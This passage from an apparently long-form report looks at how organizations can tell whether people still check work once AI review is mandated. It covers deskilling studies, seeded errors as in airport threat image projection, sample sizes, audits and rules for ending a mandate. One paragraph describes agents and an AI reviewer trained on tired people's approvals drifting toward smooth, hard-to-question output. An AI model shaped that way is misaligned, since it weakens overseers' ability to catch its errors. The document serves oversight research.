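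*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce the decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

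| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. This range allows for a smaller fall but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, though the two studies counted different growths.

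Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Under a mandate, staff keep using the AI, as the Polish doctors did, so a loss might not fade. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues did find that unaided detection held up while AI was in use, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal." But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

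Taken together, these studies make loss of skill a possibility worth measuring. They don't justify assuming that it will happen.

### The argument that overseeing AI wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The supervisor gets less practice at the underlying work, approves one routine request after another and loses track of what the agent is doing, and so is badly prepared when the agent fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation."

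Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor smooth output, which is harder to question. The same could happen to an AI reviewer if its developer tuned it to produce the findings that people accept most often.

The paper is an argument based on research into over-reliance, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and developers' accounts of supervising coding agents. It reports no new experiment. Some of the developers found the job stultifying, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but the paper has no data on whether the same overseers catch fewer of an agent's errors as the months go by.

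Such evidence is scarce in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The argument also fits less well where AI reviews what people write, because they still practice the work itself, though they may get less practice at finding errors.

### Why routine figures mislead

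Most organizations already record how often people approve work, how long they take and how often they override the AI. But the same change in any of these figures can have opposite causes.

| Change in the figure | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals | The work has improved | People approve without reading |
| Less time per item | People know the work better | People skim |
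| Fewer overrides | The AI raises fewer false alarms | People accept wrong findings |

Time measures can also rise when checking declines. As the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study commented less, the typical delay between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in a queue. Recording how long a page stays open excludes the queue but still includes time when the reviewer is away. Better checking doesn't always take longer, either. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found more targets in one condition than in another without inspecting more items or searching longer, although searches were longer in two similar experiments.

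Combining figures helps somewhat. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person look at long unbroken runs of approvals. Both are easy ways to decide where to look, but neither proves careless checking. If one in 87 unflagged prescriptions contains an error, even a perfect checker would approve 50 in a row more than half the time.

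People can also adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, people judged by reading time can leave the page open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and warn that employers could reuse this data for performance evaluations. An organization can only find out whether people still catch errors if it knows in advance where some of the errors are.

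### Fictitious threats at airports

Airport security has used seeded errors on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, bombs and other weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. US screeners have a monthly target, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

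Laboratory studies suggest that such a system could improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and told students afterward where it was, the students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, which had two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The gain seems to come mainly from people expecting more targets, rather than from feedback alone.

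The added displays produced no gain for a kind of target that never appeared in them, which is a serious limitation for a workplace where errors vary. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

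There is less evidence from actual airports. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* mentions some signs that a burst of practice with frequent targets helps there. Becker and colleagues say that airports use projection mainly for training and monitoring, and that it may also improve detection of real threats.

Airports have also shown how such a system can go wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one airport. About a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These defects affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictitious threats, but they may have found some of them by recognizing that the images were fake.

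Measurement can also lapse. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results in fiscal year 2013. At some of them, software problems on new X-ray machines had kept the projections switched off for an extended period. The agency in charge had no process for checking that every airport reported, and it didn't analyze national trends. But it did review the images, replacing some that nearly everyone caught and checking whether often-missed ones were unrealistically hard. An organization that seeds errors in documents or code should review those errors in the same way.

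### How many seeded errors it takes

Suppose people find 60 of 100 seeded errors. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

The true detection rate is therefore probably between 50% and 70%. That is good enough for a first estimate but too imprecise to reveal a gradual decline. Let *p₁* be the earlier detection rate and *p₂* the later one. The number of seeded errors needed in each period is:

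*n* = 7.85 · [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Fall in detection | Seeded errors per period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 95 |
| 60% to 50% | about 385 |
| 60% to 55% | about 1,530 |

These figures assume that each result is independent. An organization needs more results if a few people handle most of the errors, for the same reason that a trial needs more items when it randomizes people.

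If the clinic writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 385 seeded errors per quarter come to about 30 a week. If the AI flags none of them, the unflagged prescriptions contain 40 errors a week instead of ten, so the share with an error rises from 1.2% to about 4.5%. Staff will probably find more real errors because seeding on this scale makes errors noticeably more common. The result therefore describes how staff check while seeding continues, and the clinic can't assume that they will check equally well if seeding stops. The clinic also has to keep the number of seeded errors steady to compare one quarter with the next.

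Seeding that many errors also takes staff time, and a small team may never handle enough work in a quarter to hide 385 of them. It could pool its results with similar teams, measure over a whole year, or accept that it will notice only a large decline.

Scores for individuals are much less reliable. If 20 people share the 385 errors, each gets about 19, and the margin of error for one person is around 22 percentage points. A ranking of staff based on these scores would mostly reflect luck, so the clinic should use the combined result to judge its checking arrangements.

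Most seeded errors should be ones the AI misses, and someone has to recheck this after every change to the AI. The errors also need to vary. If every one is a wrong dose, staff may become good at finding wrong doses, and the score will rise while they overlook drugs meant for another patient. The clinic could use some kinds of error only occasionally, to test whether staff notice errors they haven't practiced finding.

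The hospital that inserted the 100 mammograms had safeguards and the radiologists' consent. A clinic that inserts prescriptions for invented patients also needs safeguards, such as a block in the pharmacy's system.

### Audits and time without the AI

Seeded errors test people only on mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a second person can reread a random sample of finished work that the AI did not flag. If the clinic's staff find four of the ten unflagged errors, six remain in 865 prescriptions. An auditor who rereads 200 will usually find no more than two, and would have to read nearly 2,900 to expect 20. This is too slow to detect a modest decline, but it can uncover kinds of error that nobody planted. The auditor can find more errors by reading a larger share of the riskiest work, but the clinic then needs to correct for this when it estimates the overall rate.

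Auditors should also sample checkers' responses to findings, including the findings they accepted as well as those they overrode. An audit of overrides alone can't detect checkers who have begun to accept wrong findings. The auditor should judge each finding before learning the checker's decision, which could influence the auditor's judgment. A sustained fall in appropriate responses would also meet the proposed definition of alert fatigue, once the organization has ruled out other causes.

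Tests with the AI switched off should continue after launch. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling regular periods without it and auditing performance separately with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task unaided regularly, so that somebody still understands the task well enough to oversee it. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough.

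If unaided performance recovers once the AI is removed, a test after a month without it could miss a loss that affects everyday work. Testing on single days without AI, scattered among normal ones as in Poland, would be more likely to detect that loss.

Taking the AI away also risks missing errors that the AI would have caught. If the work can wait, the organization can run the AI after the person has finished and before anyone uses the result. Some people may check less carefully if they know the AI will run afterward, so the organization should record whether they knew.

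### Deciding in advance when to change the mandate

People who championed a tool can find a reason to dismiss almost any bad result, so it is safer to agree before launch on how to respond to each result.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| People find fewer seeded errors with the AI on, but as many with it off | They have stopped looking | Have them record a judgment first, or reduce their workload |
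| People find fewer both with the AI and without it | They are losing the skill | Schedule regular unaided work and retraining |
| People act on fewer correct findings | Too many findings are weak | Stop showing the weakest categories |
| The AI flags a smaller share of real errors | The AI or the work has changed | Go back to the earlier version, or suspend the requirement while testing |
| Total detection is below its level before the mandate | The mandate is doing harm | End the requirement |

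The last rule is not enough by itself because, by the detection formula, a good AI can keep total detection above its old level even if staff find nothing on their own. The clinic therefore also needs a minimum for independent detection. If staff found 40% of unflagged errors during the trial, the clinic might decide to act when that figure falls below 30%.

A single bad quarter may be chance, since about one comparison in 40 will show a statistically significant fall even if nothing has changed. It would be sensible to change the order of review or the workload after one bad result, since both are easy to reverse, but to end the mandate only if the next measurement confirms the fall. Action on evidence of serious harm shouldn't have to wait for a second quarter.

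If the remedies don't work and staff still find almost none of the errors that the AI misses, the organization should stop counting their approval as a check. It could give the second reading to someone who hasn't seen the AI's review, or leave low-risk work to the AI and say openly that no person has checked it.

A mandate also needs a rule for missing data, such as the airports' unreported results. It could expire on a fixed date unless someone other than the tool's owner has confirmed that the measurements took place and that people still met the minimum.
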